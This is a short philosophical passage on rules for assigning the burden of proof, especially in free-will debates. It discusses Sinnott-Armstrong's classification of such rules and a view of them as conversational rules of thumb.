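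Sinnott-Armstrong's *Burden of Proof in Philosophy* (2026) examines rules that assign the burden by the form of a claim, by how strongly people believe it, and by the consequences of error. Lycan's and Vihvelin's rules are of the first kind, Moore's method is close to the second, and Vilhauer's standard is of the third. Sinnott-Armstrong concludes that none of these rules helps on close inspection. This worries him because he thinks philosophers need such rules to resolve many of their most important questions.

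The worry depends on what we want the rules to do. Aijaz and colleagues treat rules about who must offer arguments mostly as rules of thumb for efficient discussion, like the rule that people should normally answer questions. Such rules can be useful even when truth is the only aim. If Alice's friend says that Alice lied freely, and a guest who has read Sapolsky disagrees, the guest should give his reasons, since everyone else at the table already takes her freedom for granted. At a conference of neuroscientists, the friend might have to explain himself instead, even though the evidence would be the same.

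Massimo Pigliucci and Maarten Boudry complain, in an abstract on PhilArchive, that people often use the burden of proof as a mere rhetorical gambit. Philosophers debating free will have an obvious reason to do this. Nobody has a proof, so a philosopher who can place the burden on the other side nearly wins just by avoiding defeat.
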